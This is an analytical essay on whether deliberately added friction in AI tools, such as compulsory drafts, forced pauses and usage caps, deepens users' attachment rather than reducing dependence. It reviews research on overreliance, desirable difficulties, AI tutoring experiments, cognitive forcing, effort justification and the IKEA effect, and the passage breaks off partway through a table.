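# Can deliberate friction in AI tools deepen attachment instead of reducing dependence?

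## What is being claimed, and what its terms mean

Most makers of AI tools try to make them quick and effortless to use. Some designers deliberately add friction at chosen points, such as an extra step, an objection or a limit, hoping that people will think more for themselves and rely on the tool less. For example, a student might ask a writing assistant whether cities should charge for parking. The assistant gives no answer until the student has typed a short draft of their own position, then comments on the draft and supplies further arguments.

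After a term of this, the student may need the assistant less because they can now take a position on their own, as the designer hoped. But the student has also put work into every exchange, and people sometimes value what they have worked for. The student may end up fonder of this assistant than of easier ones, and may stay with it after a better one appears. Both could happen to the same student, who would then write well unaided but still refuse to switch. Finding out which has happened requires distinguishing dependence from attachment, and much of the research on AI use does not separate the two.

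### Friction

Friction here means a deliberate design element that makes using an AI tool slower, harder, more limited or less agreeable than it could be. It can take the form of added effort, disagreement or rationing. Added effort might mean requiring a student to write a draft, or asking users to explain a choice before the software reveals its own. Disagreement means the assistant disputes the user's opinion or argues the case against it instead of going along with it. Rationing limits how much, how long or when a person may use the tool, for instance through a daily cap on questions or a compulsory wait.

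Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, instead sort friction by its purpose. They ask whether it restrains or prompts an action, and whether it serves a goal the person already has or opens up new possibilities. Together, these two questions give four kinds of friction. The first supports self-control, and they include here the message under ChatGPT's input box that encourages users to verify information. The second interrupts habits of thought, as when a news recommender suggests opposing views. The third prompts people to act, as when Tesla's Autosteer requires drivers to hold the steering wheel. The fourth gives up efficiency for another value, as with the increasingly common requirement that academic authors state what AI contributed to their research.

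These purposes matter to a designer, but the effort required of the user matters more for attachment, and it differs greatly among these examples. The driver has to keep hold of the wheel, whereas anyone can ignore a line of small print. Some added effort also contributes to the task, as when the student's draft becomes part of the essay. Effort that contributes nothing to the task, such as holding down a set of keys to see an answer, is empty friction.

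A confusing menu or a slow server also makes a tool harder to use, but nobody put it there to change how people think, so it is bad usability. Other obstacles are intentional but serve only the company. For example, a six-screen cancellation process keeps subscribers paying by making the tool harder to leave, and someone who stays because of it may not value the tool at all.

Usage caps are harder to classify because a company may cap messages to reduce computing costs, to sell a more expensive plan or to protect people from overuse, and users often cannot tell which. A cap counts as the well-meant friction discussed here only if it is meant to protect people. But the motive may make little difference to how people react while they wait for the cap to reset, so studies of purely commercial limits can still be relevant to rationing.

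### Four things called dependence

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 empirical studies of problematic AI use. Researchers used "overreliance", "dependency" and "addiction" interchangeably, and some studies gave no definition. People use the word "dependence" for at least four things: accepting wrong answers, losing a skill, using a tool a lot, and needing it emotionally.

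Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or when one's own judgement would have been better. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. They give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole, though the programmer may have the expertise to do otherwise. Experimenters can measure reliance by asking for an answer before and after the AI gives its advice, then counting how often people switch to the AI's answer or measuring how far they move a numerical estimate towards it. To identify overreliance, experimenters must also know when the AI was wrong. Rejecting good advice is also a failure, which researchers call underreliance, so a design that led people to reject everything would eliminate overreliance but leave them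 worse off. Ibrahim and colleagues list friction, such as an extra click or a disclaimer, among the remedies because it slows people down when they are making a decision.

Loss of skill is a decline in what a person can do without the tool. Ibrahim and colleagues describe what they call overdependence, in which people use software in place of their own judgement and learning over a long period. This can happen even when the software is right, since a student who accepts only correct solutions may still forget how to find one. They are not very worried about narrow losses, such as slower mental arithmetic among people with calculators, because the calculator is highly reliable and the skill is self-contained. They worry more about critical reasoning and writing, where in their view language models are not yet reliable enough to make up for the loss, and where a decline would affect how people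 judge information in general.

In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) compared definitions across 51 publications and concluded that use can be frequent or personally important without amounting to dependence. Yan reserves that term for impaired control or harm to how a person functions. By this definition, an accountant who keeps an assistant open all day for work may not be dependent on it.

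Someone with an emotional need for a tool feels unable to manage distress without it. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026) is a systematic review of how people react when companies alter or withdraw companion chatbots. It describes emotional dependency between humans as excessive reliance on another person for affection, which can involve compulsive behaviour and displace other support. According to the review, the evidence does not establish this pattern as a clinical disorder in the case of companion chatbots.

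Dependence here means a state in which a person does worse, or feels unable to cope, without the tool. It includes loss of skill and emotional need, but not heavy use, nor overreliance, which is a kind of mistake. Almost anyone does worse without a useful tool, so evidence of lost skill comes from comparing what a person can do unaided now with what they could do unaided before they had the tool, or with what a similar person who never had it can do now.

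Questionnaires often blur these boundaries. Dagnino and colleagues describe a study of learning whose scale asked people whether they found it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, whether it was like an intimate friend, and whether they always preferred it for finding information. People may answer yes to the last question only because ChatGPT works well. Other researchers adapted their scales from ones for smartphone, social media and, in one case, fast-food addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) makes a related criticism, that questionnaires modelled on addiction symptoms may confound emotional with functional dependence.

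Suppose a designer requires users to write a draft before an AI tool will help them, and their score for "AI dependence" drops by a fifth. The users may have learned to work alone, or they may have come to find the tool annoying. A single score that mixes reliance on the tool with feelings about it can't show which happened.

### Attachment

Attachment here means valuing a particular tool beyond its usefulness. Attached users may be reluctant to switch, become distressed if they lose the tool, or defend it against criticism. A student who cannot write an essay without AI but would accept any assistant is dependent on AI without being attached to a particular one.

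Attachment also varies independently of how much someone uses a tool. Imagine a translator who runs forty documents a day through one assistant but would switch to a competitor tomorrow for a slightly better price, and a retired teacher who opens an old model three or four times a year to write condolence letters and protests to the company when it announces the model's removal. The translator uses the tool far more, but only the teacher is attached. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) makes a similar point about conversational systems. The same amount of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in how a person regulates emotion.

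Distress at loss occurs among ChatGPT users as well as users of companion apps. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app. They compared posts from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika's update, in February 2023, removed erotic roleplay. ChatGPT's, in August 2025, introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering. Negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent of the total for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

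People who post on Reddit are more likely than the general public to be heavy users, and a negative post can be an ordinary complaint that a product has got worse. Expressions of loss are therefore better evidence of attachment than the overall rise in negativity. People also seem to form weaker bonds with general-purpose tools than with companions, so findings about companions may not apply to a writing assistant. According to a summary from Harvard, Replika users rated their companion closer than every human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

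Psychologists often use the word attachment more strictly. In attachment theory, a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them as a safe haven in distress, treats them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. According to *Human-AI attachment* (2026), scholars disagree about whether research on AI must keep to this definition. Some insist that it should, and object that existing work has drifted away from it.

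Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and colleagues applied strict definitions of this kind to the existing studies in a critical narrative review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that they examined 12 original studies (ten peer-reviewed, two preprints) and distinguished between physical robots, scripted chatbots and generative systems. They concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They see a wide spectrum of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder.

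In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90 percent reported loneliness and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is consistent with attachment, but it doesn't establish whether the students would have suffered if separated from Replika, or whether Replika gave them confidence to do anything else. The review also has limits. It did not pool results statistically, the detailed logs of its original search no longer exist, and its set of studies is not exhaustive. It shows that proof of such bonds is missing, but it does not rule them out.

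Given the review, an argument about friction can't cite the chatbot literature as settled evidence that people attach to AI tools as they do to parents or partners. Attachment as defined above is much weaker. It includes only one of the four functions in attachment theory, distress at separation, so a person can be attached to a fountain pen or a text editor without seeking comfort from it. Attachment in this sense doesn't imply illness, or even harm. Boles quotes De Freitas as saying that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se", and that it can give people a sense of security. The risk De Freitas sees is that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

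### The claim as an argument

The claim that friction can deepen attachment rests on four premises:

1. Friction makes users pay a cost.
2. Paying a cost raises the value that people place on something.
3. That something is the tool, and not only the users' own work.
4. The raised value makes users use the tool more, or leave it less readily, than its quality warrants.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 fails if users avoid the burden. For example, the student can type a line of nonsense to get past the assistant's request, or have a different AI write the draft. The premise may also fail for a student who enjoys drafting and doesn't find it a burden.

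Premise 2 is the surprising one, because extra demands usually put people off, and a student who has to write a draft every time may just resent it. The reasons to expect the opposite come largely from research outside AI, on the IKEA effect (people value a product more when they have assembled it themselves) and on strict churches, whose heavy demands seem to go with strong commitment.

Even if effort does raise value, people may come to value the work they produced rather than the tool. The student who drafted a position may be proud only of the essay. Friction would then have strengthened psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, without changing the student's opinion of the assistant. A finding that people are prouder of their essays can therefore support premises 1 and 2 without testing premise 3. To test premise 3, researchers have to ask about the tool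 separately, or offer people a substitute and see who takes it.

If the student does come to think more highly of the assistant, that opinion may be correct. Drafting first may be a desirable difficulty, meaning one that lowers performance during practice but improves it later. If so, an assistant that requires drafts is better for the student than one that does not, and staying with it is a sound choice. A higher opinion may also have no effect on behavior, since people can praise a tool and hardly ever open it. Testing Premise 4 therefore requires a record of how much people use the tool, a separate test of how readily they would switch to a better one, and a measure of the tool's quality that does not rely on users' ratings.

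## Difficulty that improves learning and judgement

The best evidence that difficulty can help people comes from memory research that is much older than chatbots.

### How slower practice leads to better recall

Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, study why conditions that slow students down often leave them knowing more. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011), they distinguish performance, which a teacher can observe during a lesson, from learning, a lasting change that the teacher can only infer, ideally from a test given later or in a different setting.

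In their theory, every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how firmly a memory is embedded and how well it connects to other things the person knows. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, which depends heavily on recent exposure and surrounding cues. A hotel guest can recite their room number all week and forget it soon after checking out, because its retrieval strength was high but its storage strength was low. A childhood address may take a minute to recall, but it then stays easy to remember because its storage strength is high.

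In this theory, performance at any moment depends only on retrieval strength. Storage strength slows forgetting and speeds up relearning. Practising something that is already fully accessible adds little or no storage strength. Recalling something half forgotten adds more, so some forgetting between sessions is useful.

This explains why several ways of slowing down practice help later. A student who spaces out study sessions has to recover what has faded since the last one, whereas a student who crams may do well the next morning and remember little afterwards. Self-testing works because retrieving a memory strengthens it, so trying to recall a chapter can help a student more in the long term than rereading it, even if no one gives them the right answer. People also remember an answer better if they work it out from what they already know than if someone shows it to them, which psychologists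 call the generation effect.

The benefits of difficulty can be large. Bjork and Bjork describe a study by Rohrer and Taylor in which people learned formulas for the volumes of different solids. One group practised one kind of solid at a time, and the other practised the kinds mixed together. A week later, the mixed group solved 63 percent of new problems, and the other group solved 20 percent.

A failed attempt can also help. In another experiment they cite, learners took a test they were bound to get wrong, and then learned more from studying the material. If this carries over to essays, a student who has to draft a position on parking charges may get more out of the assistant's comments even when the draft is poor. That is an extrapolation from memory experiments, though a reasonable one.

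The Bjorks stress that many difficulties are undesirable. A difficulty helps only if it triggers the mental processes that support understanding and memory, and holding down a set of keys triggers none of them. The learner must also be able to overcome it, so the same friction can help one user and be useless to another. For example, a student who knows nothing about city finances can't generate an argument about parking revenue, so the compulsory draft only gets in their way.

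### Why people prefer the easier way

Learners judge their own learning poorly because they mistake retrieval strength for storage strength. In one experiment, people practised three keystroke patterns and then predicted how well they would do the next day. Those who had practised the patterns mixed together predicted their scores quite closely, while those who had practised one pattern at a time were markedly overconfident because practice had gone so well.

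Experiencing the result doesn't always correct the mistake. Kornell and Bjork asked people to learn the styles of 12 painters from six paintings each, sometimes showing one painter's work all together and sometimes mixing it with the others'. Most people identified new paintings better after the mixed presentation, but when asked after the test, most said that seeing each painter's work together had helped them more. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, warn that teachers and parents fall for the same illusion when they manage other people's learning.

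Chatbots seem well suited to producing this illusion. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* describes a "pitfall of fluency", in which learners treat a polished, easily read answer as a sign that they have understood. According to *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning*, a student who asks ChatGPT to summarise a chapter also hands over the operations they should be practising.

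Users may therefore give their best ratings to the assistant that teaches them least, and abandon one that was doing them good. Designers who rely on satisfaction scores may then misjudge which assistant helps more. People also often dislike a useful difficulty at first, which counts against the idea that friction usually deepens attachment, at least in the short term.

*Dealing with Desirable Difficulties* reports, however, that students find such methods most effortful when they are new. With longer, supervised use, the perceived effort tends to fall while students' sense of how much they are learning rises. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Professor Gosline, who studies how people work with AI, says that people get used to friction quickly and often fail to notice when it has improved their performance. So a student who warms to a demanding assistant over a term may have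 noticed that it works, or may hardly notice the effort any more. Either would look like attachment caused by effort, but would not be.

### Two mathematics tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the best-known test of these ideas with a chatbot, which took place in a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes, with nearly a thousand students in total, to one of three kinds of help with mathematics. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum.

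A session began with a teacher reviewing a topic. Students then solved practice problems with whatever help their group had, and took an exam alone, without books or laptops. Every exam question closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

The control group practised with textbooks and notes. The second group had GPT Base, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 that resembled ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to ask for the student's work so far, give hints, and never supply the full solution. The researchers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, written by teachers.

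The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each tutor, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding them together gives these averages:

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base (unrestricted) | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor (guided) | 0.645 | 0.317 |

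With GPT Base, students scored 48 percent higher than the control group in practice and 17 percent lower in the exam. With GPT Tutor, they scored 127 percent higher in practice, and their exam results were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The guided GPT Tutor prevented most or all of the loss in exam performance, but students learned no more from it than from a textbook. Its restrictions look like a desirable difficulty only when compared with the unrestricted GPT Base.

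The comparison also tests more than friction, because GPT Tutor had the right answers and GPT Base often did not. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answer to each problem, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Bastani and colleagues think copying is a likelier cause than students being misled by these mistakes, and they have some evidence. GPT Base's logic errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions. Its arithmetic errors, which high school students should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much. In the chat logs, students with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer.

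I would still want a group that received correct solutions with no restrictions.

That comparison also matters most as models improve, because current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. Copying their answers would raise practice scores further and give students even less reason to work a problem out.

Despite its restrictions, students used GPT Tutor more than other students used GPT Base. They sent more messages per problem, the number grew with experience, and they spent 13 percent more time with it. A simple explanation is that reaching a solution through hints takes more messages than asking for it. These results measure only the amount of use, and nobody tested whether the students would have resisted switching to another tutor.

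Students in both groups overestimated their progress. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse or learned less than the control group. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, but they had not. Such overestimates could keep people loyal to a tool that helps them less than they think, but effort need not be the cause. The GPT Tutor group had just scored very well in practice, and could have mistaken those scores for evidence of learning.

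Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, also notes that the study was limited to one subject in one school and to short-term results, and that it took place when chatbots were a novelty. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan, "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering."

A newer experiment shows that an unrestricted chatbot can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students could use any AI tool in half the sessions and none in the rest. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher, against a baseline of 56.3 percent. About three quarters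 of the gain remained a week later.

These students mostly used AI to explain concepts. Those allowed to use it spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching for information. Students who used the chatbot for explanations kept their test gains after a week, while those who used it to write lost the improvement in their essays once they had to work alone. But students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Students with AI also enjoyed the work more and estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately. This suggests that enjoyment and learning can increase together, and that people do not always misjudge which tools help them.

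Contractor and Reyes also cite a study by Shen and Tamkin with the opposite result, in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it. The effect seems to depend on whether the tool takes over the part of the task that the learner needs to practise. If it does, friction may be worth the inconvenience, but there is less for friction to correct when people already use the chatbot as a tutor.

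### Making people think before they accept advice

People often use AI to make a good decision rather than to learn. A doctor who consults a diagnostic program, for example, wants the right diagnosis but may rely on the program too much. Cognitive forcing is friction meant to prevent this overreliance by making people reason before or while they see advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt hasty diagnoses.

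In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this kind of difficulty to AI advice. People seemed to take the presence of an explanation as a sign of an AI's competence, although designers had hoped explanations would help them spot its mistakes. The researchers asked 199 people online to look at pictures of meals, pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. One group had no help. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one of these also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain.

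The other three groups each faced a form of forcing. One had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. Another had to choose first and could revise the choice after seeing the suggestion. The third had to wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The wait leaves time to think about the meal, so even a delay with no added task may prompt useful thinking.

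Forcing reduced overreliance compared with the two designs that showed explanations at once, though people still accepted some bad suggestions they would have avoided alone. People relied less on wrong advice in the designs they found harder, liked less and trusted less. These results concern the quality of people's decisions and their opinion of the interface. They suggest that friction reduces goodwill toward a tool somewhat, at least within a single session, which is too short to show whether a bond would form later.

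Newer evidence is less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and then wrote a draft from it. Their 214 participants reviewed five plans and drafts, three of which contained a planted error. After an initial judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed".

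People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who imagined a step failing accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. It is therefore unclear whether either exercise was better than none, and the paper's conclusion that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than its main comparison supports.

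The paper's raw results and its statistical model contradict each other. In the raw results, the group that looked for assumptions judged the plans most accurately. In the model, which adjusts for individual differences, that group was the least accurate, at 33 percent against 52 percent for the control group. The model exactly reverses the order of all four groups, and tasks with planted errors change from harder to easier. This would happen if the model had counted mistakes as correct answers, but the paper does not give this explanation, so neither set of results is safe to rely on.

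The ratings are more relevant to attachment. People who did both exercises gave higher helpfulness ratings than people who did only one, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. They also rated the combination as more mentally demanding than looking for assumptions alone was rated, so the more demanding option seemed more helpful, unlike in the meal experiment. The differences were small, and people were rating the exercises rather than the AI tool, so this is at most a hint that effort can make a feature seem more valuable than it is. People may simply have assumed that two prompts must help more than one.

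### When friction only reduces use

Friction can also work in a much simpler way, by discouraging people from using the tool. In an early study, *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 100 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could press a button to see a language model's answer. In the friction group, anyone who had outscored the model on a subject in a short opening quiz had to click a second button each time they wanted help with that subject.

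People in the friction group asked for help less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues find this encouraging because people solved more problems on their own. But the result is about how much help people used. Unchanged accuracy could mean that people thought harder and made up for the missing help, or that the help had made little difference.

Requests also fell in biology, where nobody had to click twice. The second button came with a reminder of how the user's quiz score compared with the model's, and people may have concluded that the model was weak in general. The friction group did rate the model's accuracy lower across all four subjects, and their confidence in themselves tended to rise. The reminder may have reduced requests more than the extra click did, but the study can't separate their effects. The drop in biology isn't clearly a benefit,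 because no participant had outscored the model there. Some of those who stopped asking may have passed up good advice, which would be underreliance.

This is a success for a designer who only wants people to use the tool less. It doesn't show that anyone learned more or judged better, and it gives no reason to expect attachment to increase or decrease. People who ask for help less often may value the tool less, or may just find the second click annoying.

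### The case against frictionless AI

*Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) is the broadest recent defence of difficulty. The three psychologists use "friction" to mean the experience of difficulty while pursuing a goal, whether or not a designer put it there. They argue that moderate difficulty helps people learn, gives their work meaning and keeps them motivated, and that AI threatens these benefits by removing too much difficulty.

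Their argument about learning rests on desirable difficulties. On meaning, they cite evidence that people who work for something feel more competent and value the product more highly. On motivation, they warn of a possible cycle in which people hand a task to AI, lose the habit of working at it, and then rely on AI more. They extend the argument to relationships. Loneliness, like hunger, prompts people to relieve it, so an AI companion that soothes it may remove the motive to look for friends. Friends also provide disagreement and correction that an agreeable companion does not.

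The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The Turkish experiment supports the claim about learning, while the American experiment shows that easy access to AI need not harm learning. The cycle of declining motivation is a prediction. The evidence on meaning complicates the case that friction is good for people's thinking. Zohar and colleagues report that people see more purpose in even objectively meaningless tasks when difficulty is added. If so, a feeling of meaning doesn't show that the difficulty did any good, and empty friction might produce that feeling as well as a useful exercise would.

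They raise the objection that washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers also remove effort, and hardly anyone wants to give them up. They reply that AI targets intellectual and creative work, and that it removes beneficial difficulty along with the tedious kind. The second reply matters more because it concedes that some friction has no benefit. They describe the relationship between effort and meaning as an inverted U, in which moderate difficulty helps and too much overwhelms. But they don't say how a designer could find the peak for a particular task or person.

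People can easily underestimate how much time forced pauses take, because the pauses delay good advice as well as bad. Suppose a pharmacist checks 60 AI recommendations a day and the software adds a 30-second wait to each, for a total of half an hour. If 57 of the recommendations are correct, at most three of the waits can prevent an error, and that number shrinks as the AI improves. The waits might still be worthwhile if a mistake could kill someone or if they help maintain the pharmacist's own skills, but they would waste the time of someone choosing a restaurant.

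People also differ in how much difficulty they can bear. Zohar and colleagues think it would be cruel to deny an isolated 85-year-old widow an AI companion for the sake of friction. They also expect shortcuts to harm experienced workers less than beginners who haven't yet built the skill. A student with dyslexia may spend a whole hour on a compulsory draft that a classmate finishes in ten minutes.

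In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing helped people more if they were high in "need for cognition", a lasting tendency to seek out and enjoy mental effort. If everyone gets the same friction, people who were already inclined to think may therefore benefit more than those whose overreliance it was meant to correct.

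## Effort justification and the IKEA effect

In the meal experiment, people liked the more demanding designs less, which is how they usually react to effort. Given two options with similar rewards, people and other animals learn to take the easier one, a tendency psychologists call the law of least work. A meta-analysis by David (2024) found that mental effort feels unpleasant across a wide range of tasks and populations.

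Premise 2, that people value something more when they make sacrifices for it, seems to contradict this. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, argue that people tend to avoid effort, but that it can also make them value its results more and can be enjoyable in itself. A mountaineer may love a climb because it is hard without becoming attached to the equipment.

Effort justification is the tendency to value something more because one has worked or suffered for it. Much of the added value appears only after the effort is over, so someone can dread a task, and would gladly have paid to avoid it, but still think more of the result afterwards. The effect can only occur in people who go through with the effort, so it can exist even when many others give up or never start.

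### Embarrassing initiations

Members of clubs with harsh initiations often think highly of their club, but this may be because people with only a mild interest won't put up with the initiation. Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, removed this difference in initial interest by assigning people to initiations at random.

Their participants were 63 college women who had volunteered for group discussions on the psychology of sex. Each believed she was joining a group that had been meeting for several weeks. Twenty-one women joined immediately. The rest first had to pass an "embarrassment test", supposedly because shy members spoiled the discussions. Twenty-one of them read five words such as "virgin" and "petting" aloud to the experimenter. The other 21 read out 12 obscene words and two vivid descriptions of sex from contemporary novels.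 Everyone who took the test passed.

Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was the group talking live. It was a recording of three students discussing sexual behaviour in animals, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The speakers mumbled, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. Afterwards the women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales, each from 0 to 15.

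Total ratings averaged 195.3 after the severe test, 171.1 after the mild one and 166.7 with no test. (The control group's published subtotals add up to 170.1, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.) Women who took the severe test gave significantly higher ratings than either of the other groups, about 14 percent above the mild-test group. The mild test made no detectable difference compared with no test, so having to do something to get in was not enough by itself to raise ratings.

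Each condition had 21 women, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The women rated the group minutes after hearing it, and the experiment ended there, so we don't know whether the severe test would have made them attend more meetings or turn down a livelier group.

Aronson and Mills based their prediction on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict and try to remove the conflict. A woman who has taken the severe test knows that she embarrassed herself to join a group, and then finds the group tedious. She can't undo the test, but she can decide either that it wasn't so bad or that the group is better than it sounds. It is harder to dismiss the test after 12 obscene words than after five harmless ones, so she improves her opinion of the group instead.

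Effort justification works only if the woman has no better explanation for taking the test. If the experimenter had forced her to take it or paid her well for it, that would have explained why she did it, and she could have admitted that the group was boring without feeling foolish. The experimenter therefore stressed that nobody had to take the test, and one woman did refuse. But because all the women were free to refuse, the experiment can't show whether that freedom mattered.

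Aronson and Mills also told the women that the test was new and that existing members had never taken it, so that a shared ordeal would not make the women feel close to the group.

### Electric shocks and student societies

Besides embarrassing the women, the explicit passages in the severe test could have aroused them or made them curious about the group. The women could also have felt relieved that the discussion was so tame, or pleased with themselves for passing. Or a dull conversation may just have seemed pleasant after an unpleasant test. In *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), Gerard and Mathewson tried to rule out such explanations by replacing the obscene words with electric shocks.

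The British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015) describes the procedure. Half of the participants had signed up for a discussion club, and half for a psychology experiment. The future club members believed they were taking a new test of whether they could remain objective in a discussion. Participants were sprayed with perfume from the ceiling, saw paintings by Picasso and Matisse, heard a shoot-out from *Billy the Kid*, and received three electric shocks 15 seconds apart. In each half, some people got weak shocks and others got strong ones, which most of them rated "extremely unpleasant". Some then heard they had passed. Finally, everyone listened to a worthless recorded discussion about cheating in college.

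Future club members who had received stronger shocks rated both the discussion and the speakers more highly. Stronger shocks had no such effect on people who thought they were only in an experiment. Relief or contrast should have affected both sets of participants alike, because both had felt the same pain before hearing the same recording. Pleasure at passing doesn't explain the result either, since future members who heard that they had passed thought less of the group. Pain seems to have raised the group's value only for people who had endured it in order to join.

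The evidence from real initiations is less clear. Lodewijkx and Syroit (2001), in *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations*, compared newcomers to two Dutch student organisations. One sent about 200 women to a week-long camp, where they dug ditches, slept little, had barely enough to eat and stood through roll-calls of up to four hours. Back in the city, they attended evening gatherings where senior members might bully them in front of everyone. The other organisation took 47 men and women camping under much gentler conditions.

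The researchers compared 46 newcomers from the milder organisation with two random samples of 46 from the harsher one. They found no support for the idea that severity increases liking. People's ratings of the initiation's severity had almost no relation to how much they liked the group. Newcomers in a worse mood tended to like the group less, and newcomers who spent more time chatting and joking with others liked it somewhat more.

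The organisations also differed in size, politics and the sex of their members, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Newcomers to a real society may have less to justify than someone who hears a boring tape, because they can expect friends and parties in return. Still, the study suggests that any effect of effort justification can be small compared with the enjoyment of other people's company.

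### Boxes, origami and Lego

In these experiments, people suffered to get access to something others had made, whereas the IKEA effect concerns things people make themselves. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) reported four experiments in which people could spend their own money on what they had built.

In one experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected one that was already assembled. Each student then bid the most they would pay for the box. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Bidding too low could only lose students a purchase they wanted, so they had good reason to bid honestly. Builders bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.50 for the others. The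 boxes were identical and could not be customized, so a better fit with the builders' tastes does not explain the difference.

The origami experiment, with 106 people, measured how far builders' valuations differed from other people's. Novices folded a paper crane or frog and offered an average of 23 cents to keep it. Other people offered 5 cents for the same pieces and 27 cents for origami by experienced folders, so the novices valued their own work almost as highly as others valued the experts'. Builders didn't seem to realise that their view was unusual. When the researchers asked another 14 students to fold cranes, the students bid an average of 19 cents and guessed that the average student would bid 21.

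The Lego experiment tested whether building something raises its value to the builder even if it is then taken apart. Each of 118 people received a set of 10 to 12 pieces. Some received their set ready-built, some built it, and some built it and took it apart again. They all bid on both their own set and a partner's different one. People who had built their set offered 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. The difference was not significant in the other two groups. Those with ready-built sets offered 32 and 26 cents, and those who had taken theirs apart offered 43 and 29 cents, although they had done the most work and could have rebuilt the set in moments.

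In the last experiment, 39 people worked on an IKEA box, but some had to stop two steps before the end. Those who finished bid an average of $1.46 for it, and those who stopped early bid 59 cents, even though they had all the parts and little work left. People who described themselves as keen on do-it-yourself projects generally bid more, but finishing the box seemed to raise bids whether or not they were keen.

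Norton and his co-authors conclude that labour increases value only when it succeeds. They have good evidence that finishing matters, but weaker evidence that unfinished work adds nothing. The last experiment had no comparison group with a ready-made box, and a box that still needs assembly is worth a little less anyway. In the Lego experiment, people still offered 14 cents more for the set they had taken apart than for their partner's, and a larger study might have found that difference statistically significant.

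All these sums are small, and people named them for objects they had just made. The experiments didn't test whether builders thought better of IKEA or Lego, or whether they would have turned down a better box from another shop.

### Five explanations

Effort could raise value in several ways, and each leads to different expectations about when the effect should be strongest.

| Explanation | Why value rises | When it should rise most |
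|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | A better opinion of the result removes its conflict with the effort | The effort was unpleasant and freely chosen, and brought no other reward |
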